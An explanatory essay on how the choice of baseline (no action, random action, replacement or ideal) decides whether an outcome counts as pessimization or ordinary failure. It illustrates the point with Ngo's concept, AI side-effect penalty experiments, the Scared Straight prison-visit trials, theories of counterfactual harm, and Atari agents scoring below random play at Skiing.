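# Baselines for Calling an Outcome Pessimization Rather Than Failure

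## What pessimization means and why the verdict depends on a baseline

Pessimization means bringing about the opposite of one's own goal. The word is the antonym of optimization, and programmers used it first. A compiler is a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes a *pessimizing compiler* as one that does so many clever things to the code that the result is worse than "the straightforward or obvious hand translation". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has applied the word to people, organisations and political movements.

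Ngo observes that people with an ambitious goal can fail in two ways. They can leave the world much as it was, or they can achieve the opposite of what they wanted, and he calls only the second pessimization. One of his examples is technology for pushing asteroids off a collision course with Earth. If nobody gets it to work, the project has merely failed. But dangerous asteroids hit Earth very rarely, so once the technology exists, the most likely cause of an impact may be someone misusing it to aim an asteroid at us, in which case the engineers have raised the risk they meant to lower.

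He distinguishes three types of pessimization. Direct pessimization occurs when an enemy acts in order to damage your interests, as in revenge or terrorism. Indirect pessimization occurs when your own actions help other people bring about the opposite of your goal, even though they aren't trying to hurt you. Perverse pessimization occurs when the group nominally devoted to a goal works against it, for instance because its members would lose their standing if the problem went away.

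If a stranger damages your interests while pursuing his own, Ngo counts it as indirect pessimization only if your own actions made the damage much easier to do. Otherwise it may be an accident or negligence. In 2026 he clarified that pessimizing does not mean reaching the worst possible result. Like "optimize", the word describes movement in a direction. Just as someone can optimize a factory without making it perfect, someone can pessimize a cause by pushing it backwards only a little.

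Both points require a comparison. "Easier" means easier than under some other course of events, and "backwards" means back from some point. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo argues that people doing alignment research (work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend) did a lot to advance capabilities research (work that makes the systems more powerful), contrary to their stated plan. He claims that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted with great power", though he does not say with confidence that faster AI progress was bad for the world. Whether the charge is fair depends on what would have happened otherwise.

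### Why "worse than before" is not a baseline

The easiest comparison is between the world before an action and the world after it, but it is misleading because it includes changes that would have happened without the action.

Computer scientists ran into this problem when they tried to stop artificial agents from causing side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) gave simulated agents a task and subtracted points for changes to their surroundings. Measuring change requires a baseline state to compare against. One of their test worlds is a grid representing a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves along the belt one square at a time, and a customer eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the sushi.

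When the researchers measured change from the starting state, the eaten sushi counted against the agent because the dish had been there at the start and was now permanently gone. Under two of the three measures of change they tried, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt so that the customer could not eat it. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so adding the penalty made the outcome worse. When the researchers instead measured change from the state the world would have reached had the agent done nothing, the agent stopped interfering and scored close to 1. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which describes a larger test environment for side effects, says that a starting-state baseline "counts all natural dynamics as side effects".

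People also misjudge one another's efforts by comparing the outcome with how things stood before, and the error can go in either direction. A road-safety campaign that begins just as traffic starts to grow may save many lives even though deaths rise. An official who slows an improvement already under way can truthfully say that things are better than when he took office. For some goals, the passage of time alone makes the outcome look worse. If the aim is to maximize the years left before some event, then five years later there are five fewer, unless the expected date has moved.

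### Four alternatives to compare with

A baseline is an alternative course of events that we compare with the actual outcome. Four baselines recur in arguments about whether somebody made things worse, and people often don't say which one they are using.

The no-action baseline is what would have happened had this actor abstained and everyone else responded as they really would. Others' responses matter because people act differently when someone stays out. The meaning of "abstained" matters too. Krakovna and colleagues define inaction for their agents as a null action with the same effect as switching the agent off for a moment, but they point out that this fails when the agent is driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any given moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee all over the seats would incur no penalty. The same problem arises for people who are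 already in charge of something. A manager can defend almost any decision by comparing it with walking out and leaving the job undone, but the fairer comparison is usually with never having taken the job.

Medicine has a similar difficulty. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from what they call the most widely accepted account of harm in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off had nobody performed it. They then loosen this account by comparing the action with a chosen default. For the harm a drug does, the natural default is a placebo. For a doctor's negligent decision, they think the default is standard clinical practice, since the complaint is about how the doctor treated the patient.

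The random-action baseline is the spread of outcomes from actions drawn by chance from a stated set of options. Comparing an outcome with it isolates the contribution of choosing. Suppose a donor studies fifty charities with care and picks one. If a random pick would on average have done more for the donor's goal, something in the studying pointed the wrong way. A commenter on *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, an essay critical of Ngo's term, distinguishes errors of reasoning that only add noise to beliefs from those that lead specifically away from the truth. Noise alone should leave the donor no worse off than a random pick. The options have to be stated in advance, because drawing from fifty registered charities is very different from drawing from everything one could do with the money. And because the baseline is a spread, an outcome slightly below the average may be well within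 what chance produces. *SafeLife 1.0* treats even inaction as a spread of outcomes. Its simulated world is unpredictable enough that doing nothing leads to many different states, and the comparison uses their whole distribution.

The replacement baseline is what would have happened if another plausible actor had filled the same role. It is the same as the no-action baseline if a substitute was certain to step in, and the two differ more the likelier the role was to stay empty. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* applies this comparison to activist groups. A group that is doing badly can disband, but its successor may do better or worse, and the group's poor record alone does not show which.

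The ideal baseline is what an actor who made no mistakes would have achieved. Few people would openly defend it as a test of who made things worse, but it is easy to use without noticing. According to the essay that describes pessimization as ordinary failure under a grander name, Ngo compares activist groups with imaginary versions of themselves that never make mistakes. In his reply, Ngo concedes that this criticism has some force, since he had himself criticized other people's concepts for "measuring down from perfection".

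### The gap between the outcome and the baseline

All four comparisons have the same arithmetic:

gap = value of the actual outcome − value of the baseline outcome

"Value" here means value judged by the actor's own goal, in whatever unit suits that goal. A clearly negative gap is pessimization, a gap near zero is ordinary failure, and a positive gap is success.

In an invented example, a group believes that a hazardous technology is coming and sets out to give the world more years to prepare for it. The value of an outcome is the number of years between the group's founding and the technology's arrival. The technology arrives after 10 years. It would have arrived after 12 if the group had never formed, because investors took the group's warnings as a sign that the technology was worth building. If the group had chosen its actions at random from those available, the average would have been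 10 years. The organisation most likely to have taken the group's place was more excitable, and the technology would have arrived after 9 years. If the group had acted flawlessly, it could have delayed the arrival until year 20.

| Baseline | Years under the baseline | Gap for an actual outcome of 10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 12 | −2 | Pessimization |
| Random action | 10 on average | 0 | Failure |
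| Replacement | 9 | +1 | Success |
| Ideal | 20 | −10 | Pessimization |

(The 12 already allows for the chance that a substitute would have appeared. It is higher than 9 because the role might well have stayed empty.)

Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the group was a disaster, because each row bears on a different decision. Someone asking whether the group should have existed needs the first row. A funder who knows that one of the two organisations will start regardless, and can only influence which, needs the third. The first two rows together also show that the harm came from entering the field at all. Random action would have lost the same two years as the group's actual conduct, so the group's deliberations neither helped nor hurt.

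Unlike the other baselines, the ideal baseline never gives a positive gap, because nobody can do better than flawless conduct. Any actor short of perfection has a negative gap. A group that had secured 19 years, seven more than the world would have had without it, would still have a gap of −1. The gap shows how much more there was to gain (decision theorists call this shortfall regret), but it cannot distinguish actors who made things worse from those who made them only somewhat better.

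The gap must be "clearly negative" because baselines are estimates. The example stipulates that the technology would have arrived after 12 years. If we could only estimate that it would have taken between 8 and 16 years, a gap of −2 would be very weak evidence, and the right verdict would be that nobody knows.

The gap is also a net figure, so it can hide harm to some people behind benefit to others. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both therefore have a survival rate of 80 per cent, a gap of +0.3 in the probability of survival compared with no treatment. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while under treatment 2, 10 per cent of all patients die who would have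 recovered untreated (20 per cent of the 50 per cent who would have recovered). Richens and colleagues prove that the gap in expected value always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2.

So a gap near zero can mean that an effort changed little, or that it did a great deal of good and just as much harm. Ngo's contrast between changing the world very little and achieving the opposite does not quite cover the second case. Judged by its net effect, such an effort counts as a failure, though few people would say it left the world much as it was.

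Some theorists add a further condition to the definition of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) requires both that the person be worse off than under the alternative and that the outcome fall below a default level of well-being. Someone has to choose that default, and the paper describes the choice as complicated. Under such a definition, losing two of twelve years would not be a harm if ten years already met that default. Pessimization does not require this second condition. Ngo uses the term to mean movement in a direction, so the two lost years count however comfortable the remaining ten may be.

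### What to settle before comparing

Anyone who picks the baseline after seeing the result can reach nearly any verdict. Ngo makes this complaint in *What just happened?* about people inside AI companies. He writes that the past could have gone many ways without them, so incentives, or just a strong wish to have mattered, can lead them to favour the versions that suit them. One can always construct an alternative worse than what happened, and critics can just as freely imagine a better one. Naming the baseline in advance removes some of this freedom, but four other choices leave plenty of it.

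The verdict depends partly on whose action is being judged: a person's, an organisation's or a whole movement's. Verdicts on the members of a group may not add up to the verdict on the group. To vary the invented example, suppose that two organisations each did something that brought the technology forward by two years, and that either alone would have been enough. The early arrival is then overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened even without one of its causes. Each organisation has a gap of zero against no action when judged alone, but the pair has a gap of −2. Ngo thinks something like this happened in AI: researchers justified their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway, when the main candidates for "someone else" were also researchers who said they cared about alignment. If he is right, the excuse may hold for each researcher but not for the group. I don't think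 this makes the movement the only proper unit to judge, since a person deciding whether to take a job cannot make everyone else abstain too.

Anyone who calls an outcome pessimization must also specify which goal they mean, because actors usually have several, some of which serve others. More years of preparation matter only because they make a safe arrival more likely, and ten years of hard work might do that better than twelve idle ones. A group could therefore pessimize its immediate aim and still advance the purpose behind it. The charge of pessimization concerns goals the actor really professed, so Ngo can make it without claiming that faster AI progress was bad overall. The accuser must also show that the actor held the goal. Ngo describes the alignment community's plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities, but he adds that this plan does not seem to have guided the Machine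 Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, very much. Where people disagree about what counts as a good result, someone has to say whose view applies. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives the example of a parent who refuses a child ice cream. Whether the refusal did harm may depend on whether one uses the child's scale of value or the parent's.

The verdict also depends on the period assessed. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* judges the Bolsheviks probably worse than the average replacement revolution because of Stalin, but gives them some credit for eventually leading to Gorbachev and a spell of democracy. An assessment that stopped in 1950 could not have given them that credit. Krakovna and colleagues found a subtler timing problem in one of their baselines, which compares the world after each action with the world in which the agent had skipped only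 that action. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off the end a few steps later. Right after the action the vase is intact, so there is nothing to penalize. By the time it breaks, the vase is on the belt in the baseline too, so the breakage looks like something that would have happened anyway. Their remedy is to run both worlds forward from the moment of the action and compare everything that follows. An organisation can make the same mistake if it compares each new decision with the situation its earlier decisions created, because it may find every step harmless even when the steps together do harm.

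Finally, one can judge an action by its results or by what the actor could have foreseen. Richens and colleagues distinguish the harm an action did, given the outcome, from the harm one should have expected before taking it. A patient who recovers after treatment 2 has suffered no harm, but the doctor exposed that patient to a one-in-ten chance of it. In the invented example, the founders' best estimate might have been that the technology would arrive after 8 years without them and 10 with them. On that estimate, founding the group was a sound decision with an expected gap of +2, even though the actual gap was −2. Ngo's charge against people who *tend* to produce the opposite of their goals seems to require both bad results and the ability to foresee them. A single bad result may be bad luck, but it is much harder to attribute a series of them to luck when the actor could have predicted each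 one from the one before.

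## Scared Straight: measuring against no action

The no-action baseline is usually a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the action. Prison visits meant to deter teenagers from crime are a partial exception. Researchers ran trials in which some teenagers went on a visit and similar ones did not, and the second group shows roughly how the first would have fared without the visits.

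The best-known programme began in the mid-1970s at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey. Men serving life sentences met groups of teenagers for about three hours, shouted at them, and told them graphic and often exaggerated stories of rape and murder in prison. The idea was that teenagers who had seen what prison was like would try harder to stay out of it. A documentary, *Scared Straight!* (1978), followed 17 teenagers through a session. According to a textbook chapter also titled *Scared Straight*, the film claimed that all 17 had been frequently and seriously delinquent, and that three months later 16 of them had become law-abiding. It also claimed that about 90 per cent of the nearly 8,000 teenagers who had attended sessions through 1978 had had no further trouble with the law. More than 30 US states soon had similar programmes.

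### The missing comparison

The film's figures cover only teenagers who attended. A success rate of 90 per cent is impressive if most of them would otherwise have offended, but it shows no benefit if 90 per cent would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

James Finckenauer (1979), in *Juvenile Awareness Project*, compared 46 teenagers who attended the Rahway sessions with 35 who did not. The same kinds of agencies had picked both groups for a visit. When he checked juvenile court records at least six months later, 19 of those who attended (41 per cent) and 4 of those who did not (11 per cent) had a new recorded offence.

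So 89 per cent of the teenagers who did not attend kept out of trouble, about the success rate the programme's supporters claimed for it. With only 35 people in the group, the match may be partly luck, but it shows how supporters could truthfully report 90 per cent success for a programme that had helped nobody. Of the 46 attendees, 19 had no prior record, so many were not the hardened offenders people imagined. Six of those 19 had a record by the end of the study, compared with 1 of the 21 in the comparison group who had started without one.

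Finckenauer had planned to assign teenagers to the two groups at random, but not every referring agency followed the procedure. As a result, 59 per cent of the attendees had a prior record, compared with 40 per cent of the others. He found this difference was not statistically significant, but a test on 81 people can easily miss a difference that matters.

His own tables allow a better check because they separate teenagers with and without a prior record. Among those without a record, 32 per cent of attendees offended, compared with 5 per cent of non-attendees. Among those with a record, the figures were 48 and 21 per cent. The difference is about 27 percentage points in both groups and 30 in the whole sample, so prior records explain little of it. Attendees and non-attendees may still have differed in other ways, for example because agencies sent the teenagers who worried them most.

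### Nine trials and one odds ratio

Other researchers tested similar programmes. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues reviewed this work in *'Scared Straight' and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (2013), a systematic review published by Cochrane. They looked for every trial that had assigned young people to a prison visit or to no visit, either at random or by a rule such as odd and even case numbers. The nine trials they found were dated between 1967 and 1992, came from eight US states and had 946 participants in total. Almost all participants were male, and the average age in each trial was between 15 and 17. Some programmes were simply tours of a reformatory, while in one, boys lived as prisoners for 13 hours.

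The main outcome was whether a young person had a new officially recorded offence, such as an arrest or a court petition, at the first follow-up. Seven of the trials, with 794 people, reported this in a form the reviewers could combine.

| Trial | Offended again, visit group | Offended again, control group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1979 | 27 of 137 (20%) | 17 of 90 (19%) | 1.05 |
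| Virginia, 1981 | 16 of 39 (41%) | 16 of 41 (39%) | 1.09 |
| Texas, 1981 | 14 of 39 (36%) | 11 of 40 (28%) | 1.48 |
| Illinois, 1979 | 16 of 94 (17%) | 8 of 67 (12%) | 1.51 |
| California, 1983 | 43 of 53 (81%) | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2.09 |
| Michigan, 1967 | 12 of 28 (43%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 3.75 |
| New Jersey, 1982 (Finckenauer) | 19 of 46 (41%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | 5.45 |

In every trial in the table, a larger share of the visit group offended, though the difference is trivial in the first two rows. The pooled odds ratio is 1.68, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.20 to 2.36. The other two trials did not report the share who offended and found no significant difference between the groups.

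An odds ratio of 1.68 does not mean 68 per cent more offenders. Odds are the number who offend divided by the number who don't, so turning the ratio into a headcount requires a base rate, the share who would offend without a visit. Across the seven control groups it was 98 of 358, or about 27 in every 100. On that assumption:

odds without a visit = 98 / 260 = 0.377

odds with a visit = 0.377 × 1.68 = 0.633

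share offending with a visit = 0.633 / (1 + 0.633) = 0.388

About 39 in every 100 would therefore offend after a visit, compared with 27 without one. That is 11 extra offenders before rounding, with a confidence interval of about 4 to 20. The number of extra offenders depends on the base rate. The same odds ratio would raise the Illinois controls' rate of 12 per 100 to 19, and the California controls' rate of 67 per 100 to 78.

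(Simply adding up the visit groups gives 34 offenders per 100 rather than 39. Two trials with low offending rates supplied more than half of the teenagers who went on visits but well under half of the controls, which makes the visits look better than they were. Pooling avoids this by comparing like with like inside each trial first.)

If value is the number of young people per 100 who stay out of trouble, it is about 11 lower with the programmes than with no action, so the outcome is pessimization by the programmes' own goal.

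Petrosino and colleagues describe the trials behind that verdict as small and far from exemplary. When they left out Finckenauer's trial because of its faulty assignment, the pooled odds ratio fell to 1.47, with an interval from 1.03 to 2.11 that only just excludes 1, the value for no effect. They add that when Finckenauer looked only at agencies that had followed the assignment procedure, 31 per cent of attendees offended, compared with 17 per cent of controls, about half the original difference. Leaving out the larger Michigan trial, whose researchers had dropped teenagers who failed to turn up, raised the pooled ratio to 1.96. All the trials were American, and none of the seven is more recent than 1983.

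A newer analysis suggests ordinary failure. Van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency*, combined 13 studies with 1,536 participants and found no significant overall effect. But they averaged offending with other outcomes related to delinquency, so their figure does not measure the same thing as the Cochrane odds ratio. Averaging could hide an effect on crime if the visits did not change the other outcomes. Harm still looks more likely than not for the programmes in the seven trials, but its size is very uncertain, and the case that the visits helped is weak on either analysis.

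Official ratings can obscure this distinction. CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's register of crime programmes, rates the visits "Ineffective", even though its summary describes an increase in the odds of offending. Someone who read only the rating would think the visits were useless rather than harmful.

The trials can support a conclusion about whether the visits increased crime compared with no action, but nobody has established why they would. Petrosino and colleagues suggest that troubled teenagers may influence one another when adults bring them together in groups. They also considered whether brutal presentations backfire, but the 1967 Michigan programme was a tour with no presentation, and it had one of the worst results.

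### Why random assignment estimates no action

To know how the visit affects a teenager, researchers would need to know both whether he would offend if he went and whether he would offend if he did not, but they can observe only one of these outcomes. If he goes and then steals a car, nobody can tell from his case alone whether he would have stolen it anyway.

With a group, researchers can compare averages, but the difference between those who went and those who didn't has two parts:

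difference in offending = average effect of the visit on those who went + difference there would have been without any visit

The second part is the problem. If agencies send their most troublesome teenagers, the visit group would have offended more even without a visit, so the programme looks worse than it is. If they send the most cooperative, it looks better than it is.

Random assignment decides which teenagers visit the prison and which serve as controls. Because the assignment is unrelated to a teenager's temper, friends or prior record, or to anything the researchers forgot to measure, the two groups have the same expected rate of future offending before the visit. The controls don't visit, so their offending rate over the following months estimates what the visit group's would have been without the visit. This is the no-action baseline, and subtracting it from the visit group's rate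 estimates the average effect of the visit.

Random assignment can still produce lopsided groups by chance, especially with only 60 people, as in the 1967 Michigan trial. Larger numbers make this less likely, and the confidence interval indicates how much chance could have contributed to the result. The result is also a net figure, so the visit may still have kept some teenagers out of crime.

Random assignment protects the comparison only while the groups stay as they were assigned. In Virginia, 41 per cent of the visit group and 39 per cent of the controls had new court cases after six months. Later results favoured the visits, but the researchers had lost 42 per cent of the original sample by nine months and 55 per cent by twelve. They found the remaining groups still alike in age and race, which is some reassurance, but they couldn't check traits that hadn't been recorded. In the larger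 Michigan trial, dropping the no-shows could have made the programme look better than it was. If teenagers who skip appointments are also more likely to offend, the visit group lost some of its likely offenders while the control group kept similar teenagers.

A before-and-after comparison has no control group to show what would have changed anyway. In the Kansas trial, both the visit group and the controls improved between the first measurement and the last, with no difference between them. A researcher who had followed only the visit group would have reported a success. Such improvement is expected because adults tend to refer teenagers to these programmes when their behaviour is unusually bad, and such spells tend to pass. Their behaviour may also improve because they grow older or because a court is supervising them.

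The film's three-month check was also too early. In the California trial, police arrested 81 per cent of the visit group within a year, but the average time to a first arrest was 4.1 months, so many of those teenagers would have looked law-abiding at three months.

The opinions of the people involved can't replace a control group either. In Illinois, participants, parents and teachers unanimously supported the visits, but 17 per cent of the visit group had new contact with the police, compared with 12 per cent of the controls. The California visits improved the teenagers' attitudes on all eight measures, yet more of them were arrested than in the control group. A parent whose son stays out of trouble after a visit has good reason to be pleased, but she can't see what he would have done without it.

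### Harming and failing to benefit

Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. Carlson (2018) also formulates the account for benefit, on which an action benefits someone if and only if she would have been on balance worse off without it. A prison visit therefore harms a teenager who would otherwise have stayed out of trouble and is worse off for having got into it, but not one whose life would have gone the same way without the visit. The extra crimes also harm their victims, who did not take part in any trial.

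The account has trouble when the "action" is a failure to do something. Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, discusses the example of Batman not giving Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so under the definition Batman harms him by not giving them. Hardly anyone would agree, because Batman has merely failed to benefit him. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* lists this among five serious objections to the account, along with the problem of harm that someone else would have caused anyway.

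Pessimization differs from failure in the same way that harming differs from failing to benefit. Suppose, contrary to the trials, that 27 in every 100 teenagers offended whether or not they visited the prison, and that a good mentoring scheme would have reduced the number to 20. The visits then seem to have failed. But if the officials would have set up the mentoring scheme had they not arranged the visits, seven teenagers in every 100 would have been better off without the visits, and on the counterfactual comparative account the visits harmed them.

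The no-action baseline gives the more natural answer here because it removes the actor rather than one of the actor's choices. If the officials had done nothing, they would not have set up a mentoring scheme either. There would have been 27 offenders with or without them, so the gap is zero. Similarly, if Batman had kept out of Robin's affairs entirely, Robin would still have no clubs. The answer changes if another agency would have paid for the mentoring but did not because the visits were already running. The visits then displaced the mentoring, and the gap is −7.

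This does not excuse a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown. As with the manager who walks out, it is fairer to compare the outcome with what would have happened if she had never taken the job. The pool would then probably have hired someone who would have jumped in.

Klocksiem also defends the counterfactual account by distinguishing between there being harm and an agent's having *done* harm. One can then accept that there is harm in Robin's going without the clubs but deny that Batman did him any. *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023) rejects this solution and raises three sets of problems for it.

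Any reply that relies on the difference between doing something and letting it happen faces a difficulty. Suppose an uncle gives his niece £50 but would otherwise have given her £100. His action leaves her £50 worse off than she would have been, yet he seems to have given her a smaller benefit, and it would be odd to say he harmed her.

*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes a different repair. It argues that the counterfactual account goes wrong by evaluating every act by the same criterion. A situation raises particular questions about what is good for someone, and only some of the possible acts, the relevant alternatives, bear directly on those questions. If buying golf clubs was never a relevant alternative, their absence need not count as a harm. This is plausible, but someone still has to decide which alternatives are relevant, and people who disagree about a programme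 will often disagree about that too. A trial's designers have to settle this in advance, because they must decide what the control group will get.

### What the control group got

In the nine trials, "no action" meant no prison visit. Courts, probation officers, schools and families still dealt with the teenagers in the "no-treatment" control groups as usual. Most of these teenagers were already in contact with the juvenile justice system, and those in Texas and Kansas were on probation. CrimeSolutions describes the control groups as juveniles who went through "regular case processing".

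That is the right comparison for an official deciding whether to add a visit to what a teenager already gets. It can't show whether probation works, because both groups had it. None of the nine research teams reported checking what the controls received in place of the visit. Petrosino and colleagues think it very unlikely that the controls received anything like it. If some controls did get extra help that the teenagers who made the visit missed, part of the measured gap would be due to that help.

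The Texas trial shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Researchers assigned 160 boys to four groups. After six months, 36 per cent of those who had only a day in prison had a new recorded offence, as did 39 per cent of those who had only counselling, 39 per cent of those who had the prison day followed by counselling, and 28 per cent of those who had neither. The prison day looks harmful compared with doing neither, but marginally helpful compared with counselling. A judge determined to order one of the two would need the comparison with counselling, which is a replacement baseline.

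With about 40 boys in each group, none of these differences is statistically significant. All three treated groups also reported less offending than the controls, the opposite of the pattern in the court records. The reviewers trust the court records more, and the self-reports in the Kansas trial suggested harm, but official records can include only crimes that somebody noticed.

### What the design needs

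The first requirement for measuring against no action is many similar units. Even with 794 young people, the estimate ranges from 4 to 20 extra offenders per 100. Someone who wants to know whether one organisation should have existed has a sample of one and cannot randomly assign its absence. AI researchers, however, can sometimes create their own controls by training a model twice, with and without certain data.

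The comparison also works only if the programme doesn't affect the control group. Suppose a teenager came back from the prison and drew a friend in the control group into stealing cars. The friend's arrest would raise the control group's offending rate, making the visits look less harmful than they were. A few such friendships would matter little among teenagers scattered over several counties. But if a programme changes the behaviour of everyone in its field, there is no unaffected group to compare with.

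Finally, the outcome has to appear while researchers can still find the participants. Most of the pooled results come from follow-ups of six months to a year, which is long enough for many teenagers to reoffend. Virginia's researchers lost more than half of their sample within twelve months. If the effect of the visits had taken twenty years to appear, random assignment would still have created two comparable groups at the start, but researchers might have found too few of the participants to compare them.

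## Game-playing programs: measuring against random action

A computer can easily measure how well random action does in a video game by playing thousands of games with random button presses and averaging the scores. By contrast, nobody can observe what an organisation would have achieved by acting at random.

AI researchers do this with games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. They use 57 of these games to test agents, here meaning programs that learn to play by trial and error. A point means something different in every game, so researchers convert raw scores to a scale on which random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 100:

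normalized score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

The numerator is the gap between the agent's score and the random-action baseline, and the denominator only sets the unit. A more skilled human tester would change the size of the result but not its sign, as long as the tester beats random play. This matters because researchers describe the tester's skill differently. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), which still uses the standard reference scores, calls the tester professional. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) says the tester represents an average person rather than an expert.

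### A skier worse than chance

MuZero, an agent from the AI company DeepMind, learns a model of a game and uses it to plan ahead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, tested it on all 57 games. Its median normalized score was 2,041, a record at the time, but its results varied enormously from game to game:

| Game | Random | Human | MuZero | Normalized score | Verdict against random action |
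|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 243,401 | 3,658.7 | Success |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0.0 | Failure |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −100.9 | Pessimization |

The calculation for Skiing is:

100 × (−29,968 + 17,098) / (−4,337 + 17,098) = 100 × (−12,870) / 12,761 = −100.9

So MuZero was about as far below random play as the human was above it.

In Skiing, the player steers downhill through gates, and the score is the negative of the time taken. The score drops slightly at every step until the finish, where the game adds five seconds for each missed gate. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, a run takes about 500 steps with nearly perfect play, 1,300 with random play and 4,500 if the player slows down a lot.

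The paper attributes such failures to discounting. Most agents learn to maximize a total in which later rewards and penalties count for less. MuZero's discount is 0.997 per step, so a penalty 500 steps away counts for 22 per cent of its size, and one 4,500 steps away counts for almost nothing. An agent that will miss many gates can therefore improve its discounted total by delaying the finish.

Discounting also limits the penalty for going slowly. However long the run lasts, the discounted time adds up to at most 1/(1 − 0.997), or about 333 steps' worth. MuZero acts 15 times per second of game time, so this is about 22 seconds. Missing five gates adds 25 seconds. An agent that misses five or more therefore gets a better discounted total by never finishing than by finishing at any point.

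An untrained agent probably misses far more than five gates. The step counts suggest that the scores are in hundredths of a second, which would make random play's average 171 seconds. Its 1,300 steps take about 87 seconds, so the other 84 would be penalties for roughly 17 missed gates. MuZero's score would be 300 seconds, exactly the time taken by 4,500 steps of slow play.

Schrittwieser and colleagues do not explain the Skiing score, so attributing it to discounting is an inference, and there may be other causes. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* introduces an agent called C-DQN, which scored −3,697 on this game with a discount of about 0.9998, better than the human. DQN, an older method, scored −29,751 with the same settings except for the formula used to measure errors during training, so a longer horizon evidently wasn't enough for DQN.

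MuZero's result dates from 2019, and other agents have since done much better. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists scores of −4,203 for Agent57 and −3,273 for MEME, both better than the human tester's. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) reports that Agent57's best run needed 43.5 billion steps of practice to reach human level at Skiing, while the paper's own agent needed fewer than 1.5 billion. That agent learned to estimate how much each earlier moment contributed to a later penalty, and trained on those estimates instead of the game's own rewards.

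### Optimization power and its reverse

The normalized score shows how far below random play an agent fell, but not how often random play does equally badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure of rarity for good outcomes in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by the actor's preferences and a distribution saying how likely each would be without any optimization. Then:

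optimization power = −log2(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

If a random draw would do as well once in 1,024 times, the optimization power is 10 bits. Each further bit halves that probability. Yudkowsky also suggests measuring plans the same way, by the fraction of all possible plans with an expected value as high as that of the chosen plan.

To measure pessimization, one can count from the other end of the ranking. This reversal is new here and is not part of Yudkowsky's proposal:

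pessimization in bits = −log2(share of possible outcomes at least as bad as the one reached)

If 1 random plan in 64 ends as badly, the result is 6 bits, because 64 is 2 to the power of 6.

A positive number of bits doesn't show that anything went wrong. An outcome at the median gets 1 bit on both measures, since half of all outcomes are at least as good and half are at least as bad. Bits also don't measure how much damage was done, so they can only supplement the gap. The published averages for Skiing give a gap of −12,870, but calculating the bits would require the full distribution of random scores.

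Yudkowsky came close to this reversal two weeks later in *Worse Than Random* (2008), which describes "anti-optimized" states. If the average state is worth −10 and the current one −100, a random jump gains 90 on average. Someone standing in a lava pit, for example, is better off running in a random direction than staying put.

He also imagines someone trying to open a lock with 160,000 possible combinations by entering 0-0-0-0 over and over. In 1,000 attempts, this person has 1 chance in 160,000 of opening it, while someone entering random combinations has about 1 in 160. If the lock changed its combination every second, repeating 0-0-0-0 would work as well as guessing. The method is worse than chance only because the combination stays the same, a regularity that the method handles wrongly. Anyone who notices this regularity can do better than chance by never trying the same combination twice.

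The random-action baseline is useful because a person can do reliably worse than chance only if their choices are connected to the right answer but tend away from it.

### Systematic error or bad luck

The word "reliably" matters, because half of all aimless actors end up below the median of random action. A single bad result is therefore very weak evidence of anything. Suppose that an actor has ten results, each with an even and independent chance of falling below the median. The probability that eight or more do so is:

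(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 56 / 1,024 ≈ 5.5 per cent

Out of ten results, there are 45 ways for exactly eight to be bad, 10 ways for nine and 1 way for all ten. Ngo uses this kind of reasoning, though without numbers, to distrust people who tend to achieve the opposite of their goals.

The Skiing result is much harder to attribute to bad luck. MuZero's score is an average over 1,000 runs, and its normalized score was even lower, at −121.7, when Schrittwieser and colleagues began the runs from positions in human games instead of the usual starts. Agents with quite different designs failed at Skiing in the same way. An agent called R2D2 scored −30,022, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives −29,926 for one called PPO and −29,965 for one called Dreamer. Chance would not have put all of these scores within 100 points of one another. The results for Solaris and Pitfall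 are less clear, because in each game MuZero scored somewhat below random play with one kind of start and slightly above it with the other.

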